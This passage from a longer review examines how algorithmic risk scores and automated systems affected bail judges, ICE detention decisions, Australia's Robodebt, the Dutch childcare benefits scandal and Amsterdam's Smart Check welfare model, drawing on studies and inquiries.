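A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Suppose a defendant picks up a new charge while another case is pending (7 points), has no verified address (2) or income (1), has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and once missed court over a traffic violation (1). The total is 13, which is moderate risk. A single felony conviction would raise the total to 14 and the risk to high.

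The checklist scores identical answers identically, and personal dislike plays no part in its scoring. But it can add as many as three points for lacking a stable address and an income, so it tends to rate poor defendants as riskier. Its effects are therefore uneven, like those of the warehouse algorithm that counted hospital appointments as absences.

Pretrial risk tools aren't especially accurate either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six of them scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who would get into trouble and one who wouldn't, the tool would rate the first as riskier about 70% of the time.

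### Mistakes that show and mistakes that don't

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay tells the story to illustrate what is at stake in bail decisions. It also shows how hard they are to check, because nobody can find out whether White would have come to court if the judge had released him.

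A judge who worries about criticism has a reason to be harsh even with no algorithm involved, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a detained one would have appeared in court on time and harmed nobody. A loan officer is in a similar position, because a default is visible but the mistake of rejecting a good borrower is not.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turns this into a simple model. The judge compares two expected costs to their own reputation:

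- Release without money bail costs the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame for it.
- Money bail costs the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, multiplied by whatever detaining someone costs the judge.

In the model, a judge gets no blame if a defendant posts bail and then offends, because the judge was tough and the offence seems to justify that.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released without money bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets it. The judge's penalty is 10 units of blame for a bad release and 3 units for detaining someone. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 units for release and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets bail. If an official recommendation to release cuts the blame to 6 units, because the judge can point to it afterwards, the expected penalty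 for release falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The judge then releases the defendant without having learned anything new about them.

### Kentucky's natural experiment

Courts usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so it's hard to tell which changed the judges' behaviour. Kentucky introduced them separately. Under the old procedure, a court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The employee could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but the judge never heard the number of points.

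In June 2011 a new state law, meant to shrink the jail population, recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The checklist stayed the same, but judges now received a recommendation for defendants with 13 points or fewer and none for those with 14 or more. Judges could ignore the recommendation if they gave a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk."

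The legislature set the line at 14 points, far above the 4 points that would have matched what judges were already doing. About 90% of cases fell below 14 points, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. Statistics could not have settled where to put the line, because that was a political choice about how many people to release.

If a recommendation matters only for the information it carries, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it also gives judges cover, release without money bail should have become more common below the line and stayed the same above it. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law and found the second pattern. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group, from roughly a third of cases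 to roughly half. Among moderate-risk defendants close to the line, it rose by about 40%.

Those figures slightly overstate the recommendation's effect, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, and some judges may not have been hearing it before. To correct for this, Albright looked at the other boundary, between 5 and 6 points. There the risk level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump in decisions comes from the risk level alone. Comparing that jump before and after the law suggested that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she puts the recommendation's effect at 30% to 40% near the line where it changes.

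Albright also examined people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors at all. Judges could see that these people were low risk without a checklist, yet the share of lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, which is difficult to explain as a response to new information. Albright excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of those cases would have changed.

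This is strong evidence that recommendations affect judges separately from the predictions behind them, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. Albright says only that the results are consistent with that explanation. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have followed the recommendation because giving even a two-word reason takes more effort than giving none. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper, makes a similar point about defaults: once a recommendation exists, departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker, whatever they believe about the case.

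Belief in the machine's impartiality is the weakest explanation for the result. The checklist was just as impartial in May 2011 as in July, but in May judges were still setting money bail for most of the people it rated as low or moderate risk. In June they gained the legislature's backing. This kind of advice doesn't have to come from a computer, either. Albright cites research by Shawn Bushway and colleagues, which found that when someone miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines, the actual sentence tended to follow the error.

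Risk scores also gave judges only limited cover. Judges still set money bail for about half of the people who should not have needed it under the law. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance with the law would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points.

### When the advice is to detain

In Kentucky, cover made judges more lenient. The same model predicts that judges will be harsher when a tool recommends detention, because releasing the defendant anyway exposes them to more blame. For a defendant with a 10% chance of getting into trouble, and with the other numbers as before, the judge's expected penalty without a recommendation is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge releases the defendant. If ignoring a detention recommendation would double the blame, the expected penalty for release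 rises to 2 and the judge sets bail.

Albright supports this with anecdotes. A prosecutor in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that flags suicidal pupils, wondered how anyone could let a pupil go once the software had rated them high risk.

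Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) provide better evidence in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, which studies bail judges who have to win competitive partisan elections to keep their jobs. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions went back to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention did little for public safety.

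Belief in impartiality can't easily explain this timing. A score is no more neutral in October than in December, but a bad headline does more damage to a judge near an election. The sample included 38,953 hearings but few judges. The online appendix by Angelova and colleagues lists 55, of whom 17 faced re-election, all in 2017. A simpler explanation is that elections make judges tougher on risky defendants whether or not a tool has labelled them. Ruling that out would require a comparison with elections in a court that has no risk scores.

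US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the advice given by the risk-classification tool its officers use when deciding whether to hold someone. Government records described by The Intercept (2020) show that the tool could no longer recommend bond after a change in 2015. Two years later, ICE also removed the recommendation to release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that actual releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

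Officers kept following the tool's detention recommendations almost as often as before, even though these now covered people whom the old version would have recommended for release. Hausman also reports that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's advice. Officers therefore had good reason to comply even if they had no faith in the software. The change is a less clean test than Kentucky's because, as Albright points out, ICE altered the tool's predictions at the same time.

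ICE's tool is also the clearest example in this area of a system that didn't do what it appeared to do. It kept producing what looked like individual risk assessments after ICE had ruled out release as a possible result. A detainee who believed that an impartial program had weighed whether to release them would have been wrong. These studies don't address whether detainees believed this, or whether the belief discouraged any of them from contesting their detention.

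### What judges say about the scores

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Some of the judges share the popular belief that machines are impartial. One contrasted the prosecutor and defence lawyer, who each argue for a side, with "this neutral tool" whose assessment is "right down the middle". Another advised colleagues inclined to release someone to follow the score, because it drew on a vast amount of data and would be more accurate than their gut.

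Many others worried that scores rest on what defendants say about themselves, or count unemployment and old convictions too heavily. They still used the scores, especially when short of time. One judge said he looked into the reasons for a high score when he could, but found scores most useful when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file.

The judges also used the scores selectively. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" the score and added a perfunctory moral assessment of the case. In one hearing, a public defender was arguing for release, citing a low score, when the judge interrupted and ordered detention because the defendant had used a high-capacity gun magazine.

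In the interviews, judges often expressed a fear of publicity. Judges in one county described a rule named after the local newspaper: don't make a decision today that will put you in it tomorrow. Esthappan observes that judges run a political risk if they release someone against the score and the person is arrested again, but face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests. Mistaken releases are already more visible than mistaken detentions, and a score that advised against release makes them more visible still.

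Esthappan concludes that judges use scores to legitimise punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that they do so to be punitive. The judge who most plainly admitted using a score as cover was justifying leniency. When a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he would explain that a risk assessment guided the court and that the defendant had scored well. The judge who detained the man with the gun magazine also said she ignored high scores for people like a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. Interviews with 27 people can't show which kind of case is more common, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not measure outcomes.

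The interviews do establish that a risk score can give a judge cover for detention even if the judge doesn't believe in it. A sceptical judge can cite the score with a victim, a voter or a reporter in mind. The judge only needs to think that those people will see it as impartial.

### How often judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, counted how often judges overrode the risk score in 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Overrides would be rare if judges simply followed the score.

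| The tool recommended | Share of cases | Judges overrode it in |
|---|---|---|
| Release | about 84% | 12% |
| Detention | about 16% | 54% |
| Either | 100% | 18% |

Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. This is hard to reconcile with blind deference, or with a strong form of the blame theory, which predicts that judges would be afraid to reject such recommendations. Local law explains part of this, since it directs judges to release the great majority of defendants, and 83% were released before trial. Harsh overrides still slightly outnumbered lenient ones, at roughly 10 in every 100 cases against 9, because the tool recommended release much more often than detention.

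The figures record whether a defendant was released or detained, which is not always what the judge intended. Defendants given money bail count as released if they can pay it and as detained if they can't. Some of the "overrides" in both directions may therefore reflect a defendant's ability to pay more than a judge's disagreement with the tool.

Judges did respond to the tool. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The risk score shown to the judge also rose from 5 to 6 out of 6 at that point, so the drop combines the effect of the recommendation with the effect of the higher score. In Kentucky, where the risk level also changed at the cutoff, Albright could separate the two by looking at decisions from before the recommendations existed, but these data contain no such period.

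It is harder to determine whether the overrides were any good, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the later behaviour of those defendants shows how risky the whole group is. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release and had released as many people as each judge did.

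By that standard, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it needed to be, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the tool, apparently by making better use of things it didn't take into account, such as mental health and financial resources. A judge's independence therefore doesn't guarantee a useful check. The comparison holds the number of releases fixed, however, so it doesn't show whether judges detain too many people overall.

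The less accurate judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Albright suggests that fear of blame may explain this too. But vivid examples make any risk feel larger, so the reaction could equally be an honest error of judgement.

### Does the public give judges any cover?

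Judges can be wrong about what will protect them from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether Americans blame a judge less for a mistake when an algorithm recommended it. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

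In the first experiment, which pooled two samples with a total of 2,765 participants, people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a judge who decided alone. They blamed a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver 6 points more than one who decided alone. The difference between following and rejecting was not significant, and an algorithm's advice made no more difference than a probation officer's. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

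A second experiment with 1,423 people also found increases, but they were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Ozer and colleagues sensibly treat the small effects as close to zero and emphasize that they found no sign that an algorithm protects the judge. The advice also did not affect whether participants in the first experiment said they would vote for the judge.

The second experiment also looked for reasons. People who thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgement blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm, and one participant said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust, but it fits two other findings. The Dutch participants who read about discrimination in public services held the organisation just as responsible when an algorithm was at fault, and in the American survey on judges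 and AI, people thought worst of a judge who relied entirely on AI.

When the judge rejected the advice, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Most participants didn't trust experts enough for the rejected advice to count against the judge at all. An average can hide a minority like this, but a minority is sometimes enough to threaten a judge's job. The people who campaign for a judge's removal or write attack advertisements are not a representative sample of the population.

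The experiments used a story about sentencing rather than bail. A probation decision comes after a conviction, when the public may expect more deliberation than in a five-minute phone call about bail. The judge's mistake was also always a release. No participant read about a judge jailing someone needlessly on an algorithm's advice, so we don't know whether a score makes the public more comfortable with detention. This question is the closest to the claim about harsh decisions, but it's also the hardest to write a scenario for, because in real life nobody finds out that a detention was needless.

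### How much scores change in practice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed a widely used score called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time, but in many of those cases they would have decided much the same without it. Showing judges the score did not significantly change how often they were needlessly severe or wrongly lenient.

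An analysis of that trial also suggests that the score's recommendations were harsher than necessary, and harsher than the judges' decisions. If so, some people avoided cash bail because judges were willing to depart from the recommendations.

The review's other main evidence is a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which linked risk tools to less incarceration. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, though it seems to affect a fair number of people. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution.

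The review covers neither Albright's study nor Hausman's, and both found large effects. These findings probably contradict the review less than they seem to, because most researchers have studied what happens when a court starts using a score, while Albright and Hausman studied what happens when someone in authority rewrites the advice attached to it. A score that mostly matches judges' existing decisions will change little, but a legislature or agency that moves the advice far from existing practice can change a lot, in either direction.

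Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance, and report research in which the influence of recommendations shrank over time. Similarly, judges' use of the risk assessments in Kentucky rose sharply after the law, then fell just as sharply when support from court administrators waned, according to Esthappan's summary of a study by Megan Stevenson. This suggests that judges used the checklist because someone above them backed it, since judges who had come to trust it as an impartial guide would have had no reason to drop it when the administrators lost interest.

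A court could test the two explanations by choosing at random, in each case, whether to enter the recommendation in the public record or show it only to the judge. Judges who follow scores because they believe in them should follow public and private recommendations equally often, but judges who want cover should follow a private recommendation to detain much less often than a public one.

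## Welfare: automated debts and fraud flags

Research on bail covers judges far better than defendants. We know more about the people affected by two welfare scandals, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. In both countries the state used software to look for overpaid benefits, then demanded money that many claimants did not owe. Official inquiries have since established how claimants, officials, courts and ministers responded. Neither scandal was an experiment, because nobody sent similar claimants the same demands in the name of a human official. But claimants and government lawyers objected years before either government backed down. If belief in a machine's neutrality had kept people quiet, objections should have been rare until outsiders exposed the errors.

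### A year's income divided by 26

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits it suspected it had overpaid. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Claimants report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they report. The department also had their annual earnings from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that the claimant had earned that amount every fortnight. If the average was higher than the claimant's reported earnings, the department inferred that the claimant had under-reported.

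Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in total, and has no work for the other half. They claim benefit only for those 13 fortnights and truthfully report no earnings. Under an invented and simplified rule, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
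| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The worker owes nothing, but the scheme calculates a debt of $5,850. The scheme applied the same formula to everyone, and it gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains that averaging is likely to fail for people who don't work standard hours, and for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

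The department invited claimants to show that the inference was wrong and demanded repayment if they couldn't, so it did not have to prove the debt. Since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, a claimant might have needed payslips from a casual job they had left years earlier. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of roughly $4,000 each.

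### Who objected to Robodebt

The public did not defer to the computer for long. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016. Critics said that income averaging was inaccurate and possibly illegal, and they were right on both counts.

Some claimants appealed and won. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit disputes, ruled in March 2017 that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. He found that claimants had no duty to supply payslips to disprove a debt. But hearings at his level of the tribunal were private and the decisions unpublished, so other claimants with identical cases could not easily learn of them. Carney told the later inquiry that the department usually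 appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that it never challenged a ruling against a robodebt. Because its losses were not made public, the department could keep using the method on other claimants.

Most of the 400,000 left no such record of what they thought, and we can't assume that those who paid considered the debt fair. Some had no payslips to dispute it with, and others were probably frightened. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023, on the law blog barnoldlaw), but people can feel accused without believing that the accuser is impartial. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community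 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Some officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it started. The Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had a 2014 legal opinion that averaging might not comply with the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015.

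The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause. Deception explains that failure of scrutiny better than faith in software does. The method's neutrality can't have reassured Cabinet either, because nobody had described the method to Cabinet. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law.

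Ministers had adopted the scheme as a budget measure to recover money, which gave the department a reason to keep it going. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that it was remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. In her report, she also blamed attitudes to people on benefits. A summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes the points that politicians need to lead a change in those attitudes and that culture in the public service comes from the top.

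Automation did make the scheme harder to resist in one respect. A 2022 inquiry report, excerpted by barnoldlaw (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls telling her to repay a debt, although the agency had agreed to pause it while a tribunal reviewed it. The agency first suggested the calls were a scam, then admitted making them and told her adviser that they came from the computer and "they can't be overridden". It could offer only smaller repayments. The obstacle was an official who couldn't, or wouldn't, stop the calls, not any belief by the woman or her adviser that the computer was fair. If enough claimants have that experience, they may stop appealing because it seems pointless, and an observer could mistake the lack of appeals for trust.

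### A risk score and an all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch system was closer to what people usually mean by AI. The state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and the tax authority checks the claims. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection regulator, describes how it worked:

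1. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The model compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
3. It gave the application a score from 0 to 1. The more the application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher the score.
4. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month by hand, without being able to see which indicators had raised the score.

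A high score could delay the payment and lead to a request for documents. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the regulator found unlawful and discriminatory. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch, although summaries of the scandal, such as DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), often list dual nationality as a risk factor. Outside the model, the tax authority unlawfully kept records of dual nationals' second nationality and also used nationality when it looked for organised fraud. It removed the nationality indicator from the model in October 2018 because nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

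The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

A check could lead to a ruinous debt because of how the tax authority read the law. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, describes this reading in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves and be able to prove it. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the state paid €10,000, a parent who could document only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000 had to repay the full €10,000 over a €500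 gap. Some families received about €30,000 a year, and the authority could reclaim allowances going back five years.

Parliament could have prevented this when it passed the law in 2005. The advisory division of the Council of State warned it against leaving out a hardship clause, while the Council for the Judiciary advised that such a clause might lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a clause so narrow that it was no use to these parents, and widened it only in 2020.

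### Parents, courts and the fraud team

Many Dutch parents contested the demands in court. Some won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents struggled even to find out why they owed the money. They could complain only through a call centre, and the authority had apparently instructed staff in 2013 not to help them. The Venice Commission adds that the authority seems to have withheld its general instructions from the files it gave the courts.

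The judges had to decide whether a parent who couldn't document part of the cost must repay everything. That was a question of law, so they weren't deferring to an algorithm. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the administrative courts had helped keep up a "ruthless application" of the rules that went beyond what the law required. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection regulator, accused the Council of State of discrimination, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

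The risk model may have had more influence on the officials who handled the flagged files. An official who gets a file with a high score and no reasons knows only that something looks suspicious, and may read the file with hostility, especially in an agency already looking for fraud. But some of the worst treatment came from a human team. In 2013, after a public outcry over criminals who had brought people to the Netherlands to claim benefits, the tax authority set up a special anti-fraud unit. The unit investigated a childminding agency on the assumption that 80% of the parents were "bad" and 20% "good". The authority unlawfully stopped payments to whole groups of these parents and eventually found no fraud.

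Officials also judged between 25,000 and 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. The label was unjustified in 94% of those cases, and often nobody had recorded a proper reason for it. People who already believe that four in five claimants are cheating don't need a machine's authority to justify harshness.

A claim of neutrality may have delayed scrutiny in one case. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select applications for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits division admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. However, the false assurance came from the institution, and the regulator checked it by seizing documents and inspecting the systems, where it found the nationality indicator.

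Ministers and members of parliament bear a different kind of responsibility. According to the Venice Commission, pressure from politicians and the public after the 2013 fraud pushed the tax authority towards harsher methods. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, found that politicians and the press had stirred up alarm about fraud. The authority's chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo in 2017, but parliament did not see the full text until December 2020, a month before the government resigned.

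In both countries, the inquiries point to the same causes: rules that put the burden of proof on claimants, pressure to recover money, suspicion of people on benefits, and appeals that changed individual cases but not the policy. Belief in the software's neutrality could have influenced officials who left no record of their reasons, but it isn't needed to explain what happened.

### Do officials trust a flag because a computer raised it?

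An experiment can separate trust in the machine from suspicion of the claimant, which an inquiry can't easily do afterwards. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who also worked on the Dutch experiment on responsibility for discrimination, tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. They gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants stuck with the algorithm's prediction no more often than with the expert's, which is not what we would expect if people trust machines too much.

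A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's, so using an algorithm neither increased the bias nor reduced it.

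If selective adherence played a part in the childcare scandal, officials would have been most ready to believe a flag when it fell on parents they already suspected. A model that scores non-Dutch applicants as riskier would produce such flags. Manual checks, which should catch the model's mistakes, would then miss the ones that match a stereotype.

However, a third experiment found neither automation bias nor selective adherence among Dutch civil servants, the participants most like the people who handled the flagged files. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the childcare scandal had become national news, and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

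The results on automation bias show only that people trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert. An official could still trust both too much, for example by accepting every flag from the computer and every tip from a colleague with little checking.

### Amsterdam's attempt at an unbiased model

Dutch agencies kept scoring claimants after the scandal. The data protection regulator found in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

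Amsterdam was more careful than most. Its Smart Check model was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, and officials hoped it would be less biased than staff. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was excited about its potential to remove bias from the benefits system, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at picking out the right applications.

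The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, none of which was nationality, ethnicity or gender, and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model with the city's cooperation. The figures for the first version show how hard it is to say whether such a system is impartial:

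| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. No adjustment can make all of these measures equal at once if the share of applications that need investigating differs between two groups. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations.

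The city changed how much weight each past case carried in the training data, and the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. It then tried the model on real applications between June and August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias, and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim had been fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved the model that November.

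Amsterdam's officials believed that a machine could be more impartial than people, but they kept checking it. They defined fairness in advance, measured it again once the model was in use, and stopped using the model when it failed. The second measurement mattered because the city had based the claim of equal treatment in its register entry on tests done before the pilot, and anyone who relied on that claim would have been wrong within months. Going back to human caseworkers didn't give Amsterdam an impartial system either, because they too had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

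### What claimants will accept

The people in favour of Smart Check were officials. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports two studies of whether people on benefits share their enthusiasm. In the first, 987 American adults, a fifth of them claimants, considered an AI program that decided on benefit applications one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks. The program also wrongly rejected more people, by 5 to 30 percentage points. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The second study asked 1,462 British adults, about half of them recipients, about Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. In that study, the AI shortened a four-week wait by up to three weeks.

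On average, Americans gave up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and Britons gave up 5. These rates show how people traded speed against accuracy in an AI program, not whether they preferred the AI to a public servant. When the AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, British participants slightly preferred the humans, with an average of 45. The rates are also imprecise, because "5% more false rejections" is ambiguous. If public servants wrongly reject 20 people in 100, some participants may have taken the phrase to mean 25, and others 21.

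In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer from the other group's point of view, and paid the British ones for accurate guesses. In the table, zero represents claimants' own answers.

| Willingness to let the AI decide | Claimants, for themselves | Non-claimants, for themselves | Non-claimants, answering as claimants |
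|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | +5.9 | +6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |

The gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is not large, but it is in the opposite direction from what the claim predicts. Claimants, who would suffer from a wrongful denial, were less willing to have a machine decide. Dong and colleagues didn't ask how impartial the AI seemed, so claimants may have thought it unprejudiced and still not wanted it. Also, no one in the study had just been turned down.

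The last column matters for much of the research on this subject. American non-claimants gave almost the same answers when told to imagine applying for a benefit themselves as when they answered as taxpayers. British non-claimants' answers moved closer to those of claimants, but closed only about a quarter of the gap, even with money at stake. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference. British claimants were better at guessing non-claimants' answers, missing by less than a point. American claimants underestimated non-claimants' answers by 4.8 points, though relatively few claimants took part in that study.

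If non-claimants can't predict how claimants feel about an AI that handles their benefits, people with secure jobs in vignette experiments may be just as poor at predicting how they would react to being dismissed by an AI. Because most voters are non-claimants, a minister who relied on a national poll could also overestimate how comfortable claimants are with the system.

A third study asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared nearly as much as non-claimants about wrongful denials but put only about half as much weight on speed, which is surprising because they are the ones waiting for the money. Dong and colleagues think claimants may have priorities that other people don't recognise. But participants couldn't choose a human instead, so claimants who wanted one may have seen little reason to care how fast the programs were.

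Offering an appeal also made no significant difference to how willing the British participants were to let the AI decide. Half of them read that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the AI rejected their claim, and they believed it. Wang and colleagues' job seekers, by contrast, were much more likely to choose a hiring system that offered an appeal. They saw that system listed beside one without an appeal, which would have drawn attention to the difference. An appeal also takes time, and someone who needs the benefit to pay this month's rent may not be able to wait.

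## Triage and the sharing of scarce resources

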